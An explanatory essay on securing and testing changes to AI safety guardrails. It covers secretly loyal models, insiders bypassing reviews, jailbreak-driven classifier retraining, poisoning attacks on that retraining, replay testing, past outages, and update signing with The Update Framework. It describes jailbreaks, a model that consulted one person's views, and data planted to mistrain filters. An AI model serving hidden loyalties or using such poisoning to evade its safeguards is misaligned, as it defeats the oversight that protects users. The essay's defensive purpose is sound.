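Requiring two people to approve a rule change offers little protection if one executive can fire them both. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that senior executives and technical leads at leading AI companies can bypass security and monitoring requirements. The essay is about AI systems that covertly serve the interests of a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, includes AI company executives among those whom such a system might serve. It also mentions a deployed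 model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though that behavior alone does not show that anyone ordered it.

*Secretly Loyal AIs*, a proposal from October 2025, would require several people to authorize any edit to a model's constitution or model spec, the documents that describe how the model should behave. Only the alignment team, which works on making the model behave as intended, could make such edits, but many employees could read the documents. The alignment team and the staff who test the model by attacking it could also read the system prompt and its history of changes. Independent teams would have to sign off before a new model became the main one. The proposal describes these security measures as fairly well understood, but likely to slow staff down and take a good deal of engineering work.

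Wide read access may be the most useful of these ideas against a senior insider. A chief executive can pressure two approvers, but would find it much harder to hide a plainly worded change from hundreds of colleagues. The invented service could also choose a second approver who reports to a different executive, and require signatures from several people's keys so no single administrator can override the approvers.

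Public promises can give employees grounds to refuse an order. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. An engineer told to do this could point to that commitment. Chan suggests that companies could make a designated employee responsible for making sure models follow their published specs, and could state whether and when staff can report serious violations.

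### Reviewers who approve by habit

If the invented service's six analysts make 60 changes a day, each of them has to review about ten on top of their own work. Under that pressure, a reviewer may start approving anything from a trusted colleague, and the records would look the same as if the reviewer had studied every line.

Even careful reviewers can miss faults in a change. A separate fault in Claude Code made the assistant gradually lose its earlier reasoning during a conversation. The change that caused it had passed multiple human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Reviewing a system prompt is even harder. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* points out that a prompt can indicate what the developers intend but does not establish what the model will do. The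 prompt's history can at least help investigators learn who changed it, when and why.

The company can make it harder for reviewers to approve changes out of habit. Reviewers could write down how many requests they expect a rule to flag before they see the measured number. Someone who hasn't read the rule will often be far off. The security team could also occasionally submit a deliberately bad change, blocked from release, to see whether anyone rejects it. Reducing the number of reviews would also help, and a plan for the smallest rules would remove many reviews.

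### Changes that AI agents write

AI agents can produce changes much faster than people can review them. Sangfor's system already produces guardrail updates with little human work. Agents also make it harder to tell who wrote a change. If an analyst asks an agent for a rule and then approves the result, the log shows two names but only one person made a decision. The company should therefore count an agent and the person who instructs it as one author. Agents should have their own credentials, which let them propose changes but never approve them.

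It is less clear whether an AI model can serve as the second reviewer. After the Claude Code fault, Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over the changes that caused it. Given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result supports using a strong model as an additional reviewer, but a single bug that Anthropic already knew about is weak evidence for replacing the human one. If the same model writes and reviews a rule, it may also make the same mistake twice.

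Safety rules often quote attacks, which creates a further problem for AI reviewers. To judge the maintenance-mode rule, an AI reviewer would probably have to read the paragraph that got the assistant to drop its restrictions, and that paragraph might work on the reviewer too.

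## Keeping planted examples out of filters that learn from attacks

The analyst's detection rule may miss reworded versions of the maintenance-mode paragraph, so the invented service could retrain its safety classifier on the original to stop them. But one example is very little to train on, and it comes from a stranger who may want to mistrain the classifier.

### Rapid response

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to deal with the shortage of examples. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defenses within hours of their release, so the researchers aimed to adapt quickly to each new attack instead of trying to block them all in advance. When a company finds a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to drop its restrictions, a language model writes many variants that use the same trick to ask for other harmful things. The company then retrains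 its classifier on these variants and ordinary harmless requests.

The researchers tried this on six known kinds of jailbreak, using one successful example of each and up to 1,000 variants per kind. Retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions the classifier had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the researchers retrained without the variants, and about 1.3% of the time with the full set.

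Peng and colleagues also had a language model write fixed patterns from the same examples. The patterns worked well against the original attacks but much less well against the altered ones. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The researchers suspect this was partly because its harmless training examples came from the same collection of chats as the test.

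Anthropic has since adopted the method. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from outsiders who had tried to break an earlier classifier. The company sorted the prompts by date and retrained on variants of the earlier half, which cut the share of successful attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one to two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. On one set of advanced biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

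Splitting the prompts by date makes the test more realistic, but both halves came from the same exercise, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than a truly new attack would. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response helps only if the company notices an attack quickly. It may not be enough when a single harmful answer can cause serious damage.

### How Sangfor retrains its guardrail

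Sangfor has used a largely automatic process of this kind as the main way of updating its guardrail since April 2026. Ming and colleagues describe one round:

1. **Trigger.** Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal exercises, research papers and security forums. Software also picks out live conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data and groups similar ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, a person decides whether it shows a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. Confirming a threat and preparing at least 30 examples takes about two hours.
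2. **Generation.** Over about five hours, language models write roughly 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new disguise, such as requests written in classical Chinese, the system works out rewriting rules from the examples. It then applies them to harmful and harmless requests that Sangfor already has, so the guardrail doesn't learn to treat classical Chinese itself as dangerous. If the threat is a new topic, such as help with gambling, the harmless half covers the same topic.
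3. **Validation.** This takes about three hours. One layer of checks looks at the format and label of each example, and another looks at the whole batch, for instance at whether a new disguise appears across all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm. The current guardrail then judges each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guardrail got wrong or was unsure about, but only some of the easy ones.
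4. **Retraining.** The system trains a fresh copy of the base model on the new examples and on those it kept from earlier rounds, which takes about six hours.
5. **Deployment bar.** The new version must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The score, called F1, falls both when the guardrail misses threats and when it blocks harmless requests. A version that scores below 90 on the new threat goes back to step 2. One that comes closer gets about eight hours of corrective training.

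People step in only to confirm a threat and to take over any threat that the system has twice failed to fix. A round takes 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. From April to June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios. The exception was an attack in a language that the example-writing models handled poorly.

Retraining also fixed some excessive blocking. In a test on role-play requests, the original guardrail blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The retrained version blocked 1.7% and still caught about 98% of the harmful ones.

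Sangfor could save two hours a round by letting the software confirm threats. Ming and colleagues keep the human step because they think it keeps the examples clean and makes the system hard to poison. Their concern is reasonable, since anyone who can use a customer's assistant could create a group by sending 30 unusual messages. By contrast, the software in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) regularly looks for newly published jailbreak collections and adds their contents to the guardrail's knowledge without human intervention. Anyone who publishes such a collection might therefore influence what the guardrail blocks.

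### Learning rules from user reports

A company can also learn from its users' complaints without retraining anything. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that handle private data and use other software. When users report a wrong decision, a language model turns the reports into general rules in plain English. One rule allows professionals in confidential roles to share public information. The guardrail uses the relevant rules to judge later requests.

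A general rule based on one mistaken report could cause many more mistakes, so LiSA requires more evidence before using one. It counts the reports that support the rule, *s*, and those that contradict it, *c*, and takes the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution as a cautious estimate of how often the rule will be right. The guardrail uses the rule only if this estimate is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the estimate is 0.05 raised to the power 1/(*s* + 1), so four supporting reports give 0.549, just below the threshold, and five give 0.607. If one report contradicts the rule, about seven must support it.

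Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on three sets of test cases. LiSA raised the average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.818 for the unchanged guardrail to 0.962. When the researchers reversed 20% of the reported labels at random, LiSA still scored 0.917, but only 0.854 without the evidence requirement.

Random errors are easier to handle than a coordinated campaign because they tend to contradict one another. Five false reports that agree could meet the requirement, and LiSA counts reports rather than people, so one person with five accounts might be enough. The requirement also doesn't apply to the narrow rules LiSA writes where similar cases have different answers. These rules can rest on as few as two cases. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong, which their simulation did not capture.

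### When strangers supply the training material

Anthropic also relies partly on outsiders to find new jailbreaks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the company's sources: its own monitoring, outside firms that watch public forums and black markets, and a program that pays people to report jailbreaks. Rewards at the time ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. For Fable 5, Anthropic also invites security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks through the reporting platform HackerOne. These channels can turn up attacks that staff would miss, but they also let outsiders choose some of what the company learns from.

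Peng and colleagues warned in 2024 that attackers who knew about rapid response might design attacks to exploit it. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues showed that an attacker who plants about 1% of the training examples can in some cases make the retrained classifier block nearly all harmless requests on a chosen subject, or miss most of the harmful requests the attacker has prepared. They tested classifiers that Meta has released publicly, so the figures could differ for Anthropic's or Sangfor's systems.

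The researchers tested two defenses. In one, a language model screened every submitted jailbreak before the system made variants of it. It missed 10.3% of the planted submissions and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the genuine ones. The other defense, cutting out the suspicious part of a submission and keeping the rest, worked poorly. Of the planted submissions that the screen caught, 35% had nothing left after the cut, and 56% still contained some of the planted material.

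The other defense was to write the variants with a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it reads. Huang and colleagues tested it against an attack meant to get harmless questions about professional law blocked. The retrained classifier blocked 98% of these questions without the defense and none with it.

Huang and colleagues still consider both defenses incomplete. They tested fixed, handwritten submissions, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting submissions until some got through. Other researchers have already bypassed the same resistant model and various screening tools. A model chosen for its resistance may also write less useful variants.

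They also suggest that a rapid response system cannot adapt fast, generalize well and resist planted data at the same time. Testing two defenses is not enough to establish that, but the results make it hard to justify retraining on strangers' submissions without human oversight.

The problem is older than language models. Earlier systems collected suspicious network traffic and automatically wrote rules to detect computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In 2006, researchers showed that attackers could feed these systems misleading samples, so that the resulting rules missed the worm or blocked ordinary traffic. This could work even when every sample was malicious and correctly labeled, so a company can't rely only on checking that each submission is a real attack.

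### Defenses and what they cost

Suppose the invented service collects 30 examples of a new attack from outsiders, writes 100 variants of each and adds 3,000 harmless requests. The variants of each original then make up 100 of the 6,000 training examples, or 1.7%. That is more than the 1% in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so one planted submission might be enough to do damage.

The service should first record the origin of every training example, which is the account, channel and date for a submission and the original submission for a variant. LiSA already keeps a list of the reports behind each general rule. If a submission turns out to be planted, staff can delete it and its 100 variants, then retrain the filter.

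Sangfor starts from the base model, which helps because nothing from a discarded version carries over. But Sangfor also reuses old examples in all later rounds, so a planted example that nobody noticed would be used again in each one. The main drawback of recording where examples came from is the loss of privacy, because the service would have to keep strangers' messages, and some link to their accounts, for as long as it uses a classifier trained on those messages.

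Next, the service could cap how much any one source contributes. A cap of 0.5% would allow 30 examples per source, including variants. Filling the harmful half of the training set would then take 100 sources, and a new attack may come from only one. Staff could make up the shortfall by applying the attack's trick to the company's own stock of requests, much as Sangfor's software does. Attackers can open many accounts, so the service should probably count all new accounts as a single source.

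A company could also avoid outside submissions altogether. OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its own automated testing uncovered a new class of attacks. Relying on internal tests leaves outsiders little opportunity to plant examples, but the company may learn late about attacks those tests miss.

Staff can also quarantine outside examples, say for a week, before training on them. Meanwhile, other people may report the same attack independently, and staff can look into who sent the first report. If 50 reworded requests a day got past the analyst's detection rule that week, 350 would reach the model before retraining began. That may be acceptable for rude jokes, but not for help with weapons. For a dangerous attack, staff should write their own examples immediately.

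Before release, the service should test for false positives separately by topic and format, because blocking nearly all requests about one subject may barely change the overall count. Suppose a subject accounts for 0.01% of the service's traffic, or 1,000 requests a day. If a poisoned classifier blocked 98% of them, daily flags would rise from 50,000 to 50,980, which is within the service's limit of 1,000 extra flags for small changes.

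Twenty harmless requests on each of 50 topics would expose such a failure if the affected topic was among them, as would 20 requests in each common format, such as multiple-choice questions or computer code. Detecting a smaller change, like the rise Anthropic measured in biology, would take hundreds of questions on that topic. Such tests are worth having even if nobody attacks, since ordinary retraining caused that rise.

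The test requests should come from staff, because an attacker could plant examples among them, as they could in the data used to recalibrate a threshold. No list of topics will be complete, but running the new classifier in shadow mode, where the service records its verdicts without enforcing them, could reveal some missing topics. To find harmful requests that the classifier has learned to miss, the service also needs a separate set of labeled harmful prompts, like the one that exposed Shire and Kim's attack. An attacker may still choose a kind of request that the set doesn't include.

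Finally, a person should approve each round of retraining. Sangfor's staff do this before the system generates any examples, so they judge the threat and the original evidence. The invented service should also have someone read a random sample of the variants afterward. If 1% of the variants are planted, a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 about 95%. The reader would still have to recognize the planted example, which should be easier if it is a harmless law question labeled as an attack than if it is something subtler. Reading 300 variants at 20 seconds each would take 100 minutes, nearly doubling the two hours that Sangfor's staff spend on each threat.

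## Testing a change before it is released

Before users depend on a change, the invented service has to run it to find out what a classifier has learned or whether a new rule works at all. Reading the training examples only lets staff judge what the classifier ought to learn.

### The tests, from quickest to slowest

The quickest tests come first, so a broken file fails within seconds and doesn't use up a reviewer's afternoon.

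Software first checks the package's format and size. It confirms that the file is complete, that each pattern is valid and that each number is within its permitted range, which would catch the mistyped threshold of 9. It also compares the package with the previous one. If the blocklist had 4,000 entries yesterday and has 40 today, someone has probably overwritten it by accident.

The service then loads the package into a copy of the program that screens live requests, on a machine that serves no users. A separate checking tool can't replace this step, because the tool and the program may treat the same file differently. The test must also run each new rule on one request that it should match and one that it should narrowly miss. The package must also work with any older versions of the screening program still on some servers.

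The next step is replay, in which software runs the old and new versions on the same stored prompts and records both verdicts. Some of the prompts are past attacks that the guardrail must stop. The rest are harmless and come from two sources. Staff write one set so that attackers can't plant examples in it. Because employees don't write the way users do, the service also draws a random sample from live traffic. An attacker would have to send about 100,000 of the day's 10 million requests to make up even 1% of that sample.

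Replay also tests the analyst's forecast that the maintenance-mode rule would block 300 requests a day. If the rule matches 4,000 of yesterday's requests, either the pattern is too broad or the attack has spread further than anyone thought. A new system prompt takes longer to replay than a detection rule because the service has to generate and judge new answers. It does this several times for each request because the answers vary.

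A person then reviews the individual verdicts that changed, because totals can hide most of them. Suppose the old classifier flagged 50,000 of a day's requests and the retrained one flags 50,200. That net rise of 200 could result from 5,000 newly flagged requests and 4,800 newly allowed ones. The reviewer should read every changed verdict on the stored prompts. Reading all 9,800 changes from live traffic would take about 54 hours at 20 seconds each, so the reviewer reads a random sample of the newly flagged requests and another of the newly allowed ones, plus every change on the most dangerous topics.

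Finally, software breaks the results down by language, topic and customer. The word "die" may look reasonable on a blocklist against threats, but it is also German for "the", so it would block most messages in German. An English test set would not show this. One customer, such as a poison advice line that uses the assistant, might send 800 requests a day, nearly all about dangerous substances. If a new classifier blocked every one, the total number of blocked requests across the service would barely change. Business customers may also add their own instructions to the system prompt, so the service should test a new prompt in combination with theirs.

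### How a faulty rule passed CrowdStrike's checks

CrowdStrike had several of these tests in July 2024, but one of its updates still crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the crashed computers belonged to organizations that run critical services.

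CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program, called a sensor, that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the sensor extensively and released them in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sent detection rules as configuration data. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports that these updates went out 10 to 12 times a day and that, before the outage, CrowdStrike sent them to all customers at once.

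The fault dates from February 2024, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Sensor version 7.11 introduced a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 fields that such a rule could examine, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

Nobody noticed the problem for almost five months because no rule examined the 21st field. Every rule and all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there, which accepts any value. The new type of rule passed a stress test on March 5, and CrowdStrike then released four rules of this type, all of which worked.

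On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. Its validator, a program that checks rules before release, had passed both because the definitions file listed 21 fields. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, read memory beyond the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the company's reasons for releasing the rules: the stress test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier rules. None of these involved running the new rule in a sensor. If CrowdStrike had tried it on one of its own Windows machines, the machine would probably have crashed soon afterward. The success of the earlier rules was weak evidence because none of them had used the field that failed.

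CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The invented service would receive about 540,000 requests in that time. Computers that came online after the withdrawal were unaffected, but those that had already crashed still needed repair.

The root cause analysis, dated August 6, goes through the missing checks one by one:

| What was missing | What CrowdStrike changed | When |
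|---|---|---|
| A comparison of the number of fields in the definitions file and in the code | The tool that builds the sensor now makes it | In use from July 27 |
| A check by the sensor that a value exists before reading it | CrowdStrike added the check | Added July 25, with release to customers due by August 9 |
| Tests with a specific value in each field | Automated tests now do this for every type of rule | Done by August 6 |
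| A validator check against the values that the sensor really supplies | A new check in the validator | Due by August 19 |
| A test of each new rule, as well as each new type | New test procedures cover every rule | Done by August 6 |
| A staged rollout for rules | Rules go to successively larger groups, with measurements in between | Done by August 6 |

Comparing field numbers prevents this particular mistake. Testing each new rule in the sensor is more valuable because it can also reveal mistakes that nobody has thought of.

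In September 2024, CrowdStrike vice president Adam Meyers described the changes to a US House subcommittee. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Overhauls Testing and Rollout Procedures to Avoid System Crashes* reports that the tests now cover all input fields under various conditions. According to CRN, Meyers also said that "we are now treating the content updates as code".

A year after the outage, CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) described a lab that tests thousands of combinations of operating systems, hardware and other companies' software. CrowdStrike also planned to test its products as particular customers had set them up. This is the company's own account, although it hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

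### Three failures that one more test could have prevented

CrowdStrike lacked several checks at once. In three earlier incidents, it is easier to see what a single test would have done.

On January 31, 2009, Google's search engine labeled every site on the internet as potentially harmful. *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (Gaither, 2009) quotes the company's explanation that somebody had mistakenly added "/" to the list of dangerous addresses, and that a slash on its own matches all addresses.

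Google quickly restored the old file. *Google confesses to human error* (Martin, 2009) reports that the problem lasted about 40 minutes for any particular user. Google had staggered the list's release, but the warnings began everywhere within 13 minutes, which left little time to stop them. The company later promised "robust file checks".

A simple format check would test each new entry against a short list of well-known sites and reject it if it matches them all. Detection rules for AI services can also match everything by mistake. In many pattern languages, a stray vertical bar at the end of a list of phrases adds an empty phrase, which matches every request.

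A package has to load in the real program, as a failure in Microsoft Exchange shows. Exchange scans email for malware and regularly downloads updates for its scanner, each with a number based on the date. The first update of 2022 was number 2201010001. NetSec.News' *Patch Released to Fix Year 2022 Bug in Microsoft Exchange* explains that Exchange stored this number in a format that goes no higher than 2,147,483,647. On January 1, 2022, the scanner crashed, and email sat in queues on many companies' servers.

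Every update up to December 31, 2021, had a number that fit, so years of successful updates were no evidence that the next day's would work. Loading a file numbered for January on one test server in December would have revealed the problem. *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022) describes Microsoft's solution, which was to number new updates as if they came from December 33, 2021. Administrators had to apply the solution on each affected server.

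Exchange failed closed, meaning that it held back messages it could not scan. Some administrators switched off the malware scanner to get their email moving again. Microsoft had suggested this workaround but withdrew it later on January 1. An AI company whose guardrail blocks everything would face the same pressure to turn it off, so a rule that only crashes the guardrail can also leave users without protection.

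Replay could have caught McAfee's failure in April 2010. The antivirus company released an update aimed at the virus W32/Wecorl.a. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, its software mistook a legitimate Windows system file for the virus and quarantined it. The computers then restarted repeatedly. Universities, hospitals and businesses across the United States reported problems, according to AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010).

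McAfee estimated that the update affected less than 0.5% of its business customers, but it never gave the total number of machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* cites US reports that one multinational alone had 50,000 PCs restarting. Some outsiders guessed that as many as 300,000 machines were affected, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*.

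An antivirus company can scan a clean copy of each supported version of Windows before every release, and any alarm must be false. Replaying harmless prompts is the equivalent test for an AI filter. McAfee had a testing process, but it said that a recent change to its test environment had allowed the faulty file to be released. It promised extra checks for any release that affects critical system files, and a list of such files to protect from false alarms. IEEE Spectrum noted that McAfee had made a similar promise after a false alarm in 2008.

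The hypothetical service can check its test process the same way it checks its reviewers, by submitting deliberately bad changes. Each day, software could submit a pattern that matches every request, then stop all releases if the pattern passes the tests.

### Retesting when the model changes

A test result applies only to the versions tested, including the version of the AI model. Some filters read the model's internal activity and others read its answers, so both kinds receive different input after the company replaces the model, even if the filter itself is unchanged.

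Suppose a filter flags every request that scores 0.90 or more. Ordinary requests score up to 0.85, and attacks score at least 0.92. An update to the model then adds 0.06 to all scores. Attacks still score higher than ordinary requests, so a test that measures only the ranking gives the same result as before. But the filter now flags ordinary requests that used to score 0.84 or more.

This happened to the frozen 1% thresholds in Shire and Kim's experiments. The filters were probes, simple classifiers trained on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The models were public and had up to 9 billion parameters (learned numbers). To reduce the influence of chance, Shire and Kim repeated each comparison with five probes and up to 1,000 different ways of splitting the harmless prompts between setting the threshold and testing it.

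In the worst case, false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when the version of the model Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, 79% instead of 40%. Its ranking accuracy, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, fell only from 91.7% to 91.1%, and it changed no more than that in any of the 18 comparisons.

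An update to a later version of Mistral-7B had the opposite effect. The probe caught 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, while its ranking accuracy again hardly changed. False positives fell to about a twentieth of their previous level, so a company that judged its filter by users' complaints would have thought the update had improved it.

Routine updates may be less disruptive than these examples suggest. False positives at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, all of which began with a base model. The other nine were mostly updates to models that already followed instructions. False positives at least doubled in two of these and fell by at least half in one. But the researchers also presented prompts differently in the two groups, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the kind of update.

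Training a model to be safer can also disturb its filters. Shire and Kim gave one model extra training on safety data and, separately, on general instructions. After the safety training, the false positive rate was more than five times as far from its target, measured on a logarithmic scale. They tested only one model, but the result is a good reason to retest even after safety improvements.

To retest the filter, the company only has to run its stored harmless prompts through the updated model and count how many the filter flags. In 156 tests on different layers of the models, this check detected about 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved. It raised a false alarm in about 11% of the other cases. A check based on ranking accuracy detected only about 2% of the cases in which the rate had changed that much.

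If the rate has changed, the company can recalibrate by rescoring the same prompts and choosing a new threshold from those scores. In the nine comparisons where the researchers tried this, the false positive rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02% without anyone labeling new prompts. But recalibration did not always restore detection: in the case where the rate had risen most, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts afterward, compared with 40% before the update. Recalibration also depends on trustworthy stored prompts, because an attacker who can plant even a few among them may be able to make the filter miss most harmful requests.

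The invented service should treat a new model as a change to every filter that reads the model's activity or answers, and release the model and filters together only after the tests. If another company supplies the model, the service needs a version that the supplier can't replace without notice.

### How many harmless prompts are enough

Suppose the new version flags none of 3,000 harmless prompts. Its false positive rate could still be high enough to cause trouble.

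If a filter's true blocking rate is *p*, the chance that it lets all *n* prompts through is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 3,000 prompts and a rate of 0.1%, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely. If all 3,000 prompts get through, the service can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.1%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same limit as the full formula.

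Almost all of the service's 10 million daily requests are harmless, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean up to 10,000 wrongly flagged requests a day. This is ten times what the service allows for a small tightening. To lower the upper bound on the rate to 0.01%, or 1,000 requests a day, the service needs to test 30,000 prompts with no false positives. One false positive would raise the bound to about 0.016%, and the service would then need about 47,000 prompts in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 0.01%.

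These numbers are easy to reach for a detection rule, because software can run a pattern over a whole day's traffic and people need to read only the requests that it newly flags. Testing policy text takes more computation because a model has to read the policy along with every prompt. Testing a new system prompt takes even more, since the model must write full answers and a person or another model must judge them. The service may not have the resources to run 30,000 prompts for every change of this kind. It could accept a weaker bound before release, then tighten it with measurements from a small share of users.

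The false positive rate for a small group could also be well above the bound for all users. If 1% of requests are in Swahili, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 of them. Even with no false positives among those 30, the rate for Swahili could be as high as 9.5%, or 9,500 of the service's 100,000 Swahili requests a day. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 Swahili prompts with no false positives, and testing 40 languages this way would take 12,000 prompts.

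The arithmetic holds only if the prompts are independent of each other and a random sample of what users will send. Thirty questions with 100 variants each provide far less evidence than 3,000 separate questions. The result also becomes meaningless if an analyst keeps adjusting a rule until it passes a test on the same prompts. An analyst could exempt the exact sentences that the rule wrongly flagged, and the next test would look perfect. The service should therefore keep a second sample that its analysts never see and use it only for the final test.

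### What replay can't show

Attackers choose their prompts to get past the current rules, so a set of old attacks is not a random sample of future ones. If a new classifier catches all 300 stored attacks, the rule of three puts its miss rate at no more than 1% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks drawn from the same source. An attacker can also try 50 rewordings of a request and needs only one to work.

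Replay also leaves out how people react to a change. If the guardrail blocks a user's question, the user may reword it and try again four times, turning one false positive in the test into as many as five on the live service. If the assistant has refused questions about a subject for months, most people have probably stopped asking them, so the stored traffic will contain too few to predict the effect of loosening or removing the rule.

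Stored conversations become less useful for testing after the first answer that the change affects. Suppose the old assistant refused a request and the user replied, "Why not?" If the new version answers the request, that reply no longer makes sense, and nobody knows what the user would have written instead. Assistants that act on a user's behalf are even harder to test. The service can't resend emails or repeat purchases, so it needs simulated email and shopping systems, which may behave differently from the real ones.

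A narrow exemption added by an insider can also pass testing if none of the stored prompts contain the exempted phrase. Running the rule over a full day's traffic would reveal the exemption only if someone had used the phrase that day, and an attacker can wait until after the release to use it.

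## Signing updates and checking them on arrival

An attacker on the network or in the configuration service could replace a tested package on its way to the servers, which would then load rules that nobody had tested or approved. To prevent this, the company can sign each package and make the servers refuse any package without a valid signature.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function turns a file into a short code called a hash. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 64-character hash, whether the file is a one-line blocklist or a 10-gigabyte classifier. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

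An attacker who can replace a package can usually also replace a hash stored next to it. A digital signature avoids this problem with two linked keys. The company signs each package with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the servers check the signature with a public key, which anyone may know.

A small example shows how RSA, a common signing method, works. Suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the company raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A server raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash it calculated from the file. An altered file would have a different hash, and an attacker would need the 7 to sign it. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the 7 by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of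 more than 600 digits, which are too large to split in practice.

### Why one signing key is not enough

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) examined the updaters of popular operating systems and programs. Those that checked signed files relied on a single key's signature, so an attacker who had that key and could answer an updater's requests could install anything.

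Two makers of Linux operating systems had recently come close to this. In August 2008, an intruder broke into the server that signed Fedora's software. The signing key was on that server, protected by a passphrase that staff typed whenever they signed something, so the intruder might have recorded the passphrase. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one.

Around the same time, an attacker got into a signing system at Red Hat. The company kept its key in special hardware and believes nobody copied it. But the attacker still used the system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat had no secure way to make customers' computers stop accepting those versions.

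Samuel and colleagues treat being able to get any file signed as equivalent to having the signing key. A build job that signs whatever it builds gives this ability to everyone who can start the job, as the attacks on guardrails-ai and LiteLLM suggest. Carmakers face the same danger on a larger scale. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) warns that someone who stole a manufacturer's signing keys could send "malicious but validly signed firmware" to large numbers of vehicles.

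A valid signature also does not show that a file is current. Last month's blocklist still has a valid signature, so an attacker could send it again and remove the protections added since. None of the updaters in the 2010 survey used signed files to show that an update was recent. Some relied on an encrypted connection for this, and others had no protection.

### The Update Framework

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework, often shortened to TUF, to keep an update system safe even after a thief has obtained some of its keys. It grew out of the updater for the anonymity network Tor. The current specification of The Update Framework divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

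| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong | Attack it counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role and how many must sign | Offline, for rare use | A stolen key, which root can remove from the list |
| Targets | A list with the hash and size of each file, such as a blocklist | Offline | A false file |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline, though some projects automate it | Mixed versions, such as a new classifier with an old threshold |
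| Timestamp | A short-lived statement that identifies the latest snapshot | Online, because it signs automatically | A withheld update or a replayed old version |

A thief with only the timestamp key can withhold updates for a while but can't install anything. The snapshot key is useless on its own, but a thief with both keys can combine lists from different dates. To install a false file, a thief needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys, or enough root keys to replace all the others. The snapshot and timestamp keys may both be kept on networked machines, where they are easier to steal, so the targets and root keys provide most of the protection.

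The targets role can also delegate the signing of some files to other people's keys. In a trial with PyPI, Samuel and colleagues let developers sign only the libraries they maintained. The invented service could similarly let analysts sign detection rules but not the system prompt, and put exemptions in a separate file that only safety reviewers can sign. An analyst could still loosen the rules by deleting an entry from the blocklist, so the build job should flag deletions for a safety reviewer.

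### The checks for one new blocklist

Suppose the service releases version 813 of its blocklist. Each server already has a trusted copy of the root list, which the company installed along with the screening program. Under The Update Framework's specification, the server then does the following:

1. It records the time and uses that time for all the expiry checks, so nothing expires halfway through.
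2. It looks for a newer root list. If it has version 3, it accepts version 4 only with enough signatures from the keys in version 3 and enough from the keys in version 4. It repeats this until it finds no newer list, then checks that the latest one has not expired.
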